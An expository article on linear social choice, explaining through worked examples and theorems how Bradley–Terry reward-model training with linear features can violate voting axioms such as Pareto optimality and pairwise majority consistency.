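# Linear social choice: voting axioms for rewards computed from features

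## From votes on a fixed list to rewards computed from features

Linear social choice is a mathematical model of collective decisions. It represents each option as a list of numbers, called features. Each voter assigns their own weights to the features and ranks the options by weighted total, and the collective ranking must also come from a single set of weights. Ge, Halpern and colleagues introduced the model in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) to study reward models, the programs that score the responses of chatbots and other AI systems during training. Developers fit a reward model to people's judgments of a fairly small number of responses, then use it to score responses nobody has judged. People's judgments conflict, and one set of scores cannot agree with all of them, so fitting the scores amounts to holding an election. Social choice theory, the mathematical study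 of voting, has long had tests for whether an election method is reasonable. Ge and colleagues applied two of these tests to reward models and found that the standard training method fails both.

### Training a reward model

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for adjusting a language model so that people prefer its responses. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences among its responses and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses receive higher rewards. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now part of a longer series of training stages.

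OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company collected rankings to train a reward model. It hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The training data covered about 33,000 prompts. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which OpenAI regarded as quite high.

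Getting from comparisons to scores takes an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that statisticians have used since the 1950s. If candidates $a$ and $b$ have rewards $r(a)$ and $r(b)$, the model puts the probability that a person prefers $a$ at

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}.$$

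Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the probabilities where they were. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. That is the same as minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss, summed over all recorded choices:

$$\ell = \ln\left(1 + e^{\,r(\text{rejected}) - r(\text{chosen})}\right).$$

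The loss is about 0.05 if the chosen response leads by 3 and about 3.05 if it trails by 3. The loss never reaches zero, so widening the gap still lowers it when the rewards already order the pair correctly.

The rewards come from a modified language model. A language model turns a text into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and its last layer converts the final list into a prediction of the next piece of text. To build a reward model, developers usually replace that last layer with one that outputs a single number, the reward. In *CRISP* (2026), which trains reward models for cultural propriety, the new layer computes $r = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the final list of numbers for the prompt and response, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. *RRC* (2026) counts this design, the discriminative reward model, as one of two mainstream types. The other is the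 generative reward model, which writes its judgment as text.

The list $h$ is the embedding, or feature vector, of the prompt and response. If developers freeze the part of the network that computes $h$, they only need to fit $w$ and $b$. The constant $b$ cancels when two rewards are subtracted, which leaves a linear reward, the weighted sum of the features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. With a frozen embedding, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors.

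Theorists who freeze the embedding acknowledge that this is a simplification. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, note that OpenAI's embedding could keep changing during reward training and that they fix theirs to simplify the analysis. Every layer of the network in *CRISP* could also change. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, call the linear model an analytically convenient special case. The model is still relevant to practice because, when training ends, the reward is a weighted sum of the final embedding. If training has found the lowest possible loss, the weights are also the best ones for that embedding. The frozen model leaves out the effect of the comparisons on the embedding.

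### Voting rules and axioms on a finite list

The Bradley–Terry model comes from statistics, where each answer is a noisy measurement of one true reward and more answers bring the estimate closer to it. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, discuss a case where this interpretation is harder to apply. Researchers asked online workers which of two kidney patients should receive a transplant, then fitted a single Bradley–Terry model to everyone's answers. Pooling the answers is harmless if the workers share one view and occasionally make mistakes. But if they hold different views about who should get a kidney, there is no single true reward to estimate, and the fitting procedure is a voting rule even if nobody chose it as one. Ge and colleagues argue that questions about how an AI system should behave often involve this kind of disagreement.

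Here, a voting rule takes a profile (the collection of all voters' rankings) and returns one collective ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes an axiom as a constraint on such a rule. The best-known axioms are the economist Kenneth Arrow's, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*. Arrow required a rule to accept any rankings that voters might submit and always return an ordering without cycles. The rule also had to respect unanimous preferences, give no single voter the power to dictate the result, and order any two candidates based only on how voters order those two. Arrow proved that no rule can meet all these requirements when there are three or more candidates, so the practical question became which smaller sets of axioms a given rule can meet.

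Most social choice work on reward models uses two axioms. Suppose first that the list of candidates is finite and the rule may output any ranking of it. *Pareto optimality* (PO) requires the rule to rank $a$ above $b$ if every voter prefers $a$ to $b$. *Pairwise majority consistency* (PMC) requires the rule to output the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of candidates, if such a ranking exists. Often none exists, because majority preferences can form a cycle. If three voters rank $a \succ b \succ c$, $b \succ c \succ a$ and $c \succ a \succ b$, then two of the three prefer $a$ to $b$, two prefer $b$ to $c$, and two prefer $c$ to $a$.

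Ge and colleagues point out that every standard voting method satisfies PO on a finite list, but only some satisfy PMC. The Borda count, which gives a candidate one point each time a voter places it above a rival, can fail PMC. If three voters rank $a \succ b \succ c$ and two rank $b \succ c \succ a$, then $a$ beats each of $b$ and $c$ by three votes to two, and $b$ beats $c$ by five to none, so PMC requires $a \succ b \succ c$. But the Borda count gives 6 points to $a$, 7 to $b$ and 2 to $c$, so it ranks them $b \succ a \succ c$.

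Bradley–Terry training of a reward model ranks candidates exactly as the Borda count does if each candidate's reward can take any value independently of the others and every pair is compared equally often. Halpern and colleagues trace versions of this result back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Like the Borda count, training with free rewards therefore passes PO and fails PMC. Noothigattu and colleagues found the same for a wide class of statistical models, and they do not regard the PMC failure as pathological. The fitted rewards follow a strong preference (here the unanimous one for $b$ over $c$) even when this means going against a narrow majority elsewhere. One could reasonably want that from a compromise, but it is much harder to think of a reason to want a violation of PO.

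### Responses, prompts and people missing from the ballot

Social choice theory usually assumes a fixed, finite set of options and a fixed set of voters who each rank every option. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares this with RLHF, where the options are all possible texts, each evaluator compares a few of them, and the result is a function that can score any text. Dai and Fleisig treat a candidate as a prompt together with one response to it. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, but the reward function has to score every prompt-response pair.

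Halpern and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a reward model must generalize: from responses that annotators evaluated to responses they never saw, from a curated set of prompts to whatever users type, and from the sampled annotators to a broader population. RLHF requires the first because, in its last step, the language model keeps producing new responses for the reward model to score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* directly measures generalization to new people. OpenAI divided its contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the left-out contractors 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose judgments were in the training data. The drop is small, but OpenAI had selected all its contractors with the same screening test, so the result is weak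 evidence of how well they represent the public.

Free rewards are a table with one entry per candidate, so a response that nobody compared has no reward. A reward computed from features is defined for every text that has those features, and a judgment about one text carries over to texts with similar features. But this also ties the rewards together, since changing a weight to satisfy one comparison shifts the rewards of all candidates that have that feature. Halpern and colleagues observe that the same restriction that lets a reward generalize can also break the guarantees of the underlying voting rule, including the Borda count's PO guarantee.

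Dai and Fleisig argue that an axiom for rewards computed from features must specify whether it covers only the candidates and ballots seen in training or all possible candidates and all voters, a distinction that does not arise in a vote on a fixed list.

### The linear model

Ge and colleagues start from a finite list of $m$ candidates. Each candidate $c$ has a feature vector $x_c$ of $d$ numbers. A weight vector $\theta$, also of $d$ numbers, gives the candidate the reward

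$$r_\theta(c) = \langle \theta, x_c \rangle = \theta_1 x_{c,1} + \theta_2 x_{c,2} + \dots + \theta_d x_{c,d}.$$

Each voter $i$ has a weight vector $v_i$ that nobody observes, and submits the ranking that $v_i$ produces. A rule in this model takes the profile of rankings and returns a ranking that some collective $\theta$ produces. Reward-model training with a frozen embedding is one such rule. If $n_{a \succ b}$ is the number of voters who prefer $a$ to $b$, it selects the $\theta$ that minimizes

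$$\sum_{a \neq b} n_{a \succ b} \cdot \ln\left(1 + e^{\,r_\theta(b) - r_\theta(a)}\right).$$

The weight vector $\theta$ is a point in $d$-dimensional space. Candidates $a$ and $b$ tie when $\langle \theta, x_a - x_b \rangle = 0$. The weight vectors that satisfy this equation form a flat surface through the origin, perpendicular to $x_a - x_b$; with two features, the surface is a line. It splits weight space into two half-spaces, one where $a$ has the higher reward and one where $b$ does. A complete ranking determines one half-space for every pair, and the weight vectors that produce the ranking are those in all of these half-spaces. They form a cone with its tip at the origin, because multiplying $\theta$ by a positive number doesn't change the ranking. A ranking is *feasible* if its cone has an interior, which means that some weight vector produces the ranking without ties. A computer can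 check this quickly by using a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, to look for weights that give each candidate a reward at least 1 higher than the next candidate's.

Suppose three answers to a medical question each have two features, detail and caution. The table gives each answer's features and its reward from each of three voters.

| Candidate | Detail | Caution | Voter 1, weights (2, 1) | Voter 2, weights (1, 3) | Voter 3, weights (4, 5) |
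|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| $b$ | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| $c$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |

Voter 1 ranks $a \succ b \succ c$, voter 2 ranks $c \succ b \succ a$, and voter 3 ranks $a \succ c \succ b$. The tie lines are $\theta_2 = \theta_1$ for $b$ and $c$, $\theta_2 = 1.5\,\theta_1$ for $a$ and $c$, and $\theta_2 = 2\,\theta_1$ for $a$ and $b$. These three lines cut the plane into six wedges, one for each possible ranking. For someone who values both features, the ranking depends only on the ratio of caution's weight to detail's. Below 1 the ranking is $a \succ b \succ c$, between 1 and 1.5 it is $a \succ c \succ b$, between 1.5 and 2 it is $c \succ a \succ b$, and above 2 it is $c \succ b \succ a$. The middling answer $b$ comes first only when both weights are negative.

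No pair in this profile is unanimous, so PO requires nothing. The majority prefers $a$ to $b$, $a$ to $c$ and $c$ to $b$, each by two votes to one. PMC therefore requires $a \succ c \succ b$, and any positive weights with a ratio between 1 and 1.5 produce this ranking. Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss gives weights proportional to $(3, 4)$, so the rewards for $a$, $c$ and $b$ are proportional to 9, 8 and 7, which satisfies PMC.

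Suppose a new answer $d$, which none of the voters has seen, has features $(1.7, 1)$. The trained weights give it 9.1, just enough to beat $a$, although voters 1 and 3 would both prefer $a$, by 6 to 4.4 and by 12 to 11.8. The weights $(5, 6)$ would have put $a$ ahead of $d$, by 15 to 14.5. Both weight vectors rank the original three answers the same way, so they either both satisfy or both violate any axiom about the ranking of those three answers.

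With two features, every ranking of three candidates is feasible, but this isn't true of longer lists. Two features give $m$ candidates at most $m(m-1)/2$ tie lines and so at most $m(m-1)$ wedges. At most 12 of the 24 rankings of four candidates are therefore feasible, and at most 90 of the more than 3.6 million rankings of ten. More features allow more rankings. If the candidates are in general position, every ranking is feasible once the number of features is at least the number of candidates minus one. Embeddings typically have thousands of features, which is enough for a handful of responses to one prompt. But OpenAI's 33,000 prompts, with at least four responses each, give more than 130,000 candidates. Almost all rankings of a list that long are infeasible, possibly including the one that the majority supports.

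### What the model assumes about voters

Ge and colleagues assume that every voter's ranking is feasible, reasoning that the features are rich enough to capture what voters care about. Whether that is true of real annotators is an empirical question. In Arrow's terms, the model restricts both the rankings that voters may submit and the rankings that the rule may return. The first restriction makes the axioms easier to satisfy, and the second makes them harder.

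Under this assumption, at least one feasible ranking always satisfies PO, because any single voter's ranking is feasible and respects every unanimous preference. The ranking that agrees with every majority may not belong to any voter, so it may not be feasible. Ge and colleagues therefore define PMC to require that ranking only when it is feasible.

The results also assume that each voter ranks the whole list, whereas real annotators each supply only a few comparisons. This assumption strengthens a negative result, since missing data can't explain why a rule fails when it has complete rankings. But it limits a positive result, because in practice a rule that needs to know which preferences are unanimous would have to estimate them from samples.

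Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, drop the complete rankings from the model. Their candidates are all the points of $d$-dimensional space, and the rule receives only a finite set of comparisons from each voter. They also treat written principles as voters, for instance one that always prefers the less toxic response. Such principles guide the comparison of responses in Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic. They motivate linear voters with the Linear Representation Hypothesis, the idea that some high-level concepts correspond to directions in a network's embedding. PO is a more practical concern when the voters are principles than when they are crowds of people, because three principles can easily agree, while forty contractors will seldom be unanimous about anything subtle. A violation of PO then means that a response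 which is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another still gets the lower reward.

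## Majority rankings that no linear reward can produce

Some rankings are infeasible even with a single feature. In an example from *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, candidates $a$, $b$ and $c$ have feature values 0, 1 and 2. The weight vector is a single number. If it is positive, the ranking is $c \succ b \succ a$, and if it is negative, the ranking is $a \succ b \succ c$. The other four rankings are infeasible, including both that put $b$ first. For example, if the feature were length, a linear reward could rank the longest or the shortest answer first, but not the middle one.

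With one feature, this restriction never conflicts with the majority. Only two rankings are feasible, each voter submits one of them, and whichever has more than half the votes is the majority ranking. With two or more features, the majority preferences can form a ranking that no weight vector produces, even when every voter submits a feasible ranking.

### Counting the feasible rankings

Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, worked out how many rankings are feasible. Cover's illustration is an art judge who ranks paintings by a weighted average of their attributes. Let $Q(m, d)$ be the number of feasible rankings of $m$ candidates with $d$ features. Then

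$$Q(m+1, d) = Q(m, d) + m \cdot Q(m, d-1),$$

starting from $Q(m, 1) = 2$ and $Q(2, d) = 2$.

This is because adding one candidate to a list of $m$ adds $m$ tie surfaces to weight space, one for the new candidate's tie with each old candidate. Each new surface has one dimension fewer than weight space, and the old surfaces cut it into $Q(m, d-1)$ pieces. Every piece splits an existing cone in two. The new surfaces don't create any more cones by crossing each other, because wherever the new candidate ties with both $a$ and $b$, $a$ and $b$ also tie with each other, so an old surface already passes through there. Three candidates in the plane have 6 feasible rankings, so four have $6 + 3 \times 2 = 12$.

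For ten candidates, the number of feasible rankings depends heavily on the number of features:

| Features | Feasible rankings of ten candidates | Share of all rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00006% |
| 2 | 90 | 0.0025% |
| 3 | 1,742 | 0.05% |
| 5 | 128,288 | 3.5% |
| 7 | 1,575,648 | 43% |
| 8 | 2,903,040 | 80% |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 100% |

Cover also found that the share of feasible rankings, shown in the last column, equals the probability of getting at most $d - 1$ tails when tossing $m - 2$ coins that land heads with probability $1/3, 1/4, \dots, 1/m$. Most of these coins nearly always land tails, so the share falls quickly as the number of candidates grows past the number of features. With 768 features, a common size for a text embedding, about half of all rankings of 775 candidates are feasible, but fewer than one in a trillion rankings of 800 candidates are.

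These shares give all rankings equal weight, so they aren't the probability that a majority ranking is feasible. The model's voters rank candidates by the same features that the reward uses, which makes their majority ranking far from random.

The count assumes that the candidates are in general position, which Cover defines as no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on. It also assumes that no two lines joining different pairs of candidates are parallel. The corners of a square meet Cover's definition, but each pair of opposite sides shares a tie line, so there are four tie lines instead of six and 8 feasible rankings instead of 12. In such cases, Cover's number is only an upper limit. *Sweeps, polytopes, oriented matroids, and allowable graphs of permutations* (2021) traces the study of these orderings to Perrin's work in 1882 and credits Edelman and Stanley with a tight upper bound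 for any arrangement of points.

The arrangement of the points also determines which rankings are feasible. Cover compares four points at the corners of a quadrilateral with three at the corners of a triangle and a fourth inside it. Both arrangements have 12 feasible rankings. Any corner of the quadrilateral can come first, but the point inside the triangle can never come first or last. Its reward is a weighted average of the corners' rewards, so some corner always has a reward at least as high and some corner has one at least as low.

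### A majority favorite that cannot come first

Ge and colleagues use a candidate in the middle to build a profile whose majority ranking is infeasible, with three features and seven candidates. The middle candidate, $a^*$, is at $(1/4, 1/4, 1/4)$. The other six each have a single nonzero feature. Candidate $c_1^+$ is at $(1, 0, 0)$ and $c_1^-$ is at $(-1, 0, 0)$, and $c_2^\pm$ and $c_3^\pm$ are the corresponding pairs for the second and third features.

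Each of the three voters cares mainly about a different feature. Ge and colleagues define the voters' weights using a small number $\varepsilon$. The table shows these weights for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, multiplied by ten. The numbers in brackets are the voters' rewards.

| Place | Voter 1, weights (10, 2, 1) | Voter 2, weights (2, 10, 1) | Voter 3, weights (2, 1, 10) | Majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
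| 1 | $c_1^+$ (10) | $c_2^+$ (10) | $c_3^+$ (10) | $a^*$ |
| 2 | $a^*$ (3.25) | $a^*$ (3.25) | $a^*$ (3.25) | $c_1^+$ |
| 3 | $c_2^+$ (2) | $c_1^+$ (2) | $c_1^+$ (2) | $c_2^+$ |
| 4 | $c_3^+$ (1) | $c_3^+$ (1) | $c_2^+$ (1) | $c_3^+$ |
| 5 | $c_3^-$ (−1) | $c_3^-$ (−1) | $c_2^-$ (−1) | $c_3^-$ |
| 6 | $c_2^-$ (−2) | $c_1^-$ (−2) | $c_1^-$ (−2) | $c_2^-$ |
| 7 | $c_1^-$ (−10) | $c_2^-$ (−10) | $c_3^-$ (−10) | $c_1^-$ |

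Each voter ranks $a^*$ second, behind a different favorite. Two of the three voters therefore prefer $a^*$ to any given favorite, and all three prefer it to the minus candidates. The remaining pairs also have clear majorities, and the majorities form no cycle, so they give the majority ranking in the last column.

No weight vector puts $a^*$ first. Its reward is $(\theta_1 + \theta_2 + \theta_3)/4$, which is at most three quarters of $|\theta_i|$, where $\theta_i$ is the largest weight in absolute value. Either $c_i^+$ or $c_i^-$ has reward $|\theta_i|$, so it ranks above $a^*$. Only 144 of the 5,040 rankings of these seven candidates are feasible, and $a^*$ is between second and sixth in all of them.

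Four candidates are enough for the same conflict. Suppose three are at the corners of a triangle, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and a fourth, $z$, is at the origin. Voters with weights $(3, -1)$, $(-1, 3)$ and $(-1, -2)$ each rank a different corner first and $z$ second, so $z$ beats every corner by two votes to one. The majorities among the corners don't form a cycle, so there is a majority ranking, with $z$ first. No linear reward can produce it, because $z$'s reward is always the average of the corners' rewards. This conflict can't happen with only three candidates. If they are on a line, the voters have only two opposite rankings to choose from, and if they aren't, every ranking is feasible. The conflict also requires at least three different ballots, since with two, the one cast by the majority is the majority ranking.

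In these examples, the candidate that no linear reward can rank first is a compromise that is everybody's second choice and wins every head-to-head vote. In RLHF, a linear reward on these features would instead push the language model toward one faction's favorite.

### The words "if feasible" in the majority axiom

Noothigattu and colleagues found that free rewards can fail PMC. In those failures, some reward would produce the majority ranking, but the fitting procedure selects a different one. In the seven-candidate profile, no linear reward produces the majority ranking. If PMC required that ranking anyway, every linear rule would fail however it handled the votes, and the axiom couldn't be used to distinguish good rules from bad ones. PMC therefore requires the majority ranking only "if feasible".

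Hollender and Kraiczy leave these words out. Their definition requires a rule to return the majority ranking whenever one exists, so the seven-candidate profile alone shows that no linear rule satisfies PMC. In their own counterexample, the loss-based rule violates PMC under either definition. One group of identical voters holds more than half the votes, so its ranking is the majority ranking and is feasible, but the rule returns a different one.

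When the features rule out the majority ranking, PMC places no constraint on the output, however close a feasible ranking could come. In the seven-candidate profile, it allows both voter 1's ranking and the exact reverse, which negative weights produce. Voter 1's ranking agrees with the majority on 20 of the 21 pairs, differing only on $c_1^+$ and $a^*$, while the reverse agrees only on that pair. Ge and colleagues' version of Copeland's rule, which counts pairwise wins, returns voter 1's ranking.

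PO does exclude the reversed ranking, because all three voters prefer $a^*$ and the plus candidates to the minus candidates. PO leaves 18 of the 144 feasible rankings, which agree with the majority on 12 to 20 pairs. PMC is an all-or-nothing axiom and doesn't distinguish among them. An axiom that limited the number of disagreements with the majority could still rule some of them out.

Weaker axioms that constrain only first place differ in whether a linear reward can always satisfy them. Condorcet consistency requires a candidate that beats every other by majority to come first, but no linear reward can put $a^*$ first. Majority consistency, which Ge and colleagues also study, applies only to a candidate that more than half the voters rank first. That candidate tops at least one voter's ballot, and the model assumes that the ballot is feasible, so a linear reward can always rank the candidate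 first.

### Testing whether comparisons are feasible

With seven candidates, a short argument was enough to show that the majority ranking was infeasible. Longer lists call for the linear program that checks feasibility. Ge and colleagues set it up for any set $R$ of comparisons, not only for complete rankings. It looks for a weight vector $\theta$ with

$$\langle \theta, x_a - x_b \rangle \geq 1 \quad \text{for every } a \succ b \text{ in } R.$$

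The number 1 is arbitrary. If some weights give every preferred candidate a higher reward, multiplying them by a large enough number makes every gap at least 1. So the program has a solution exactly when the comparisons in $R$ are feasible together, and the solution is a weight vector that satisfies them.

For example, six comparisons are enough to test whether $a^*$ can be ranked first, with the others in any order. The same program can turn a weight vector with ties into a ranking without ties. In that case, $R$ consists of the pairs that the weights already separate, and the solution breaks the ties while keeping the order of those pairs.

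A yes or no answer doesn't say how easily the features fit the comparisons. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* measures this by keeping every weight between −1 and 1 and finding the largest margin by which a single weight vector can satisfy all the comparisons:

$$\kappa = \max_{\theta} \; \min_{a \succ b \text{ in } R} \langle \theta, x_a - x_b \rangle.$$

The comparisons are feasible if $\kappa$ is positive. For the three medical answers from the previous section, whose majority ranking was $a \succ c \succ b$, $\kappa$ is 0.25, attained at the weights $(0.75, 1)$.

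A feasible ranking can have a margin so small that the ranking is of little use. For example, if the candidates at 0, 1 and 2 have a second feature equal to 0.001 for the middle one and zero for the other two, they are no longer on a line, so all six rankings are feasible. But the best margin for $b \succ c \succ a$ is about 0.0007, and achieving it requires a weight on the second feature 3,000 times as large as the weight on the first. The reward for new candidates with ordinary values of both features would then depend almost entirely on the second feature, whose weight was based on a difference of only 0.001.

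### A certificate that no weights exist

If the program finds no solution, there is always a short proof that none exists. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* obtains it from Gordan's theorem, a nineteenth-century result on systems of linear inequalities. The theorem says that exactly one of two things is true. Either some $\theta$ makes $\langle \theta, x_a - x_b \rangle$ positive for every comparison, or there are amounts $\mu_{ab} \geq 0$, not all zero, such that

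$$\sum_{a \succ b \text{ in } R} \mu_{ab}\,(x_a - x_b) = 0.$$

Both can't be true, because multiplying the sum by $\theta$ would give zero even though every term with $\mu_{ab} > 0$ would be positive.

The amounts define a flow, with $\mu_{ab}$ units going from $a$ to $b$ for every comparison $a \succ b$. Let $\nu_a$ be the flow out of candidate $a$ minus the flow into it. The condition then becomes $\sum_a \nu_a x_a = 0$, and the paper calls a flow that satisfies it *feature-balanced*.

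For the candidates at 0, 1 and 2, the ranking $b \succ c \succ a$ has a simple one. It sends one unit from $b$ to $c$ and one from $b$ to $a$. The feature differences, −1 and 1, cancel.

In the seven-candidate profile, the majority prefers $a^*$ to everyone else, so there is an arrow from $a^*$ to each of the other six. Send 3 units to $c_1^+$, 1 to $c_1^-$, 2 to $c_2^+$ and 2 to $c_3^+$. The net flow out of $a^*$ is 8, and the weighted sum of features is

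$$8\left(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14\right) - 3(1,0,0) - 1(-1,0,0) - 2(0,1,0) - 2(0,0,1) = (0,0,0).$$

Readers can check this by hand, and it rules out every weight vector at once. It uses only four of the 21 majority preferences, so even a linear reward that satisfies the other 17 must violate at least one of these four.

Majority cycles are a special case. If the majority prefers $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, sending one unit of flow around the cycle leaves every candidate with a net flow of zero, so the flow is balanced for any features. More or better features therefore can't remove the conflict a cycle creates, although they can remove one like the conflict over $a^*$.

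The flow picture also explains why every ranking is feasible when there are at most $d + 1$ candidates in general position, meaning that none of them lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through some of the others. Net flows always add up to zero, so for these candidates the condition $\sum_a \nu_a x_a = 0$ forces the net flow at every candidate to be zero. Any flow that meets this condition would therefore have to go around in a cycle, but the comparisons in a ranking contain no cycles. With seven candidates, this guarantee requires at least six features, and the profile with $a^*$ has three.

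*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* tests how well one weight vector can serve many prompts at once. It uses data from the Habermas Machine, a project in which people in groups of five each ranked four AI-written statements on a question. Each trial pooled 500 questions, giving 2,000 candidates with 768 features each, and dropped some of the majority preferences that formed cycles. Any single question should be feasible, since it has only four candidates. On the pooled questions, the better of the paper's two methods still reversed an average of 1.4% of the remaining preferences. It would have reversed none if weights between −1 and 1 could satisfy them all by the paper's required margin of 0.00001. So in at least some trials, the majority preferences were either infeasible or feasible only by a smaller margin.

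## A unanimous preference reversed by a fitted linear reward

Bradley–Terry training respects every unanimous preference if each candidate can have any reward. If the rewards must be linear in the features, it can rank $b$ above $a$ even though every voter prefers $a$. In the previous section, no weight vector could produce the majority's ranking. Here, any voter's own weights would respect every unanimous preference, but minimizing the loss selects different weights that don't.

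### Why free rewards respect unanimity

With free rewards, as noted earlier, Bradley–Terry training follows the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random, with a small penalty on the squares of the rewards. The proof is short. Leaving the penalty aside, suppose $n$ voters each rank every candidate. At the lowest loss, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero, which gives, for every candidate $a$,

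$$\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}} = \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{n_{a \succ b}}{n}.$$

The left side is the expected number of rivals that a randomly chosen voter places below $a$ under the model. The right side is the actual average, $a$'s Borda count divided by $n$. Adding one half to both sides, as if $a$ tied with itself, makes the left side the same increasing function of the reward for every candidate. A candidate with a higher Borda count therefore has a higher reward. If every voter prefers $a$ to $b$, then $a$ earns more points than $b$ on every ballot, so PO follows.

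The penalty on squared rewards is needed because the loss alone doesn't always have a minimum. If one candidate wins all its comparisons, raising its reward always lowers the loss. Noothigattu and colleagues show that a finite optimum exists exactly when any two candidates linked by a chain of comparisons are also linked by a chain of recorded wins in each direction. With the penalty, an optimum always exists, and it still follows the Borda count.

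Noothigattu and colleagues also prove PO without using the Borda count. Suppose everyone prefers $a$ to $b$, but the fitted reward of $b$ is higher. Swapping the two rewards makes the comparisons between $a$ and $b$ fit better. Anyone who prefers $b$ to a third candidate also prefers $a$ to it, so the comparisons with other candidates fit at least as well as before. The swap therefore lowers the loss, so the original rewards weren't optimal. This argument works for any model in which a larger gap in reward makes a win more likely.

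With linear rewards, the swap is usually impossible, because exchanging the rewards of $a$ and $b$ means changing the weights, which also changes the rewards of other candidates.

### The theorem

Ge and colleagues consider every rule that chooses $\theta$ by minimizing a total penalty to which each voter who prefers $a$ to $b$ adds $\ell(r_\theta(b) - r_\theta(a))$. Here $\ell$ is a loss function that is never negative, and its argument is positive when the reward orders the pair against the voter. Their Theorem 3.1 says that the rule fails both PO and PMC if $\ell$ meets two conditions:

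- Some gap in reward has a lower penalty than a tie, or in symbols, $\inf_x \ell(x) < \ell(0)$.
- $\ell$ is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex.

Convexity means that each further unit of error adds at least as much loss as the one before. The Bradley–Terry loss $\ln(1 + e^x)$ meets both conditions, as do the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 + x)$, which is zero once the preferred candidate leads by at least 1, and $(1 + x)^2$, which is lowest when the lead is exactly 1. The first condition excludes losses such as $\max(0, x)$. With that loss, setting every weight to zero makes all pairs tie with zero loss, so every ranking counts as optimal.

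As with free rewards, finite weights may only approach the lowest loss without reaching it. Ge and colleagues therefore let the rule return any ranking whose weights can bring the loss arbitrarily close to that value. The example that proves the theorem doesn't need this allowance, because some finite weights reach the lowest loss.

Free rewards already fail PMC, so the failure of PO is the one that the linear restriction adds.

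### Six candidates and two opposed groups

The proof starts from three candidates with two features each: $a = (2, 1)$, $b = (1, 1)$ and $c = (0, 0)$. Two thirds of the voters rank $a \succ b \succ c$ and the other third rank $c \succ b \succ a$. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the rewards of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are about 0.94, 0.47 and 0. Candidates $a$ and $b$ differ by 1 in the first feature only, while $b$ and $c$ differ by 1 in both. Since the reward gap is the same for both pairs, the second feature must have zero weight, and the optimal weights are about $(0.47, 0)$.

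Ge and colleagues then add a copy of each candidate, shifted by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The copies are $a' = (2 - \varepsilon, 1)$, $b' = (1 - \varepsilon, 1)$ and $c' = (-\varepsilon, \delta\varepsilon)$, where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. The larger group ranks $a \succ a' \succ b \succ b' \succ c' \succ c$, and the smaller group ranks $c' \succ c \succ b' \succ b \succ a' \succ a$. Everybody prefers $c'$ to $c$, but the groups disagree about every other pair.

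If $\varepsilon$ were zero, the copies would coincide with the originals. Each of the three original comparisons would appear four times, and comparing each candidate with its own copy would add a constant to the loss, so the optimal weights would still be $(0.47, 0)$. For small $\varepsilon$ the optimum moves slightly, so the reward of $c'$ is about $-0.47\varepsilon$, which is below $c$'s reward of zero.

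The shift doesn't have to be tiny. The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, which give optimal weights of about $(0.42, 0.09)$.

| Candidate | Features | Larger group, weights (1, 4) | Smaller group, weights (−1, 0) | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 0.93 |
| $a'$ | (1.9, 1) | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| $b$ | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.51 |
| $b'$ | (0.9, 1) | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
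| $c'$ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| $c$ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fitted reward agrees with the larger group on 14 of the 15 pairs. The exception is $c'$ and $c$, the only pair on which both groups agree, so the fitted reward violates PO. It also violates PMC, because the larger group's ballot is the majority ranking and a linear reward with weights $(1, 4)$ produces that ranking. With free rewards, the same votes would put $c'$ well above $c$. With two voters in the larger group and one in the smaller, the Borda count gives $c'$ 7 points and $c$ 4.

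Respecting the unanimous preference would have raised the loss only slightly. The lowest loss, averaged over voters and summed over the 15 pairs, is 9.80. Among weights that don't put $c'$ below $c$, the lowest is 9.83.

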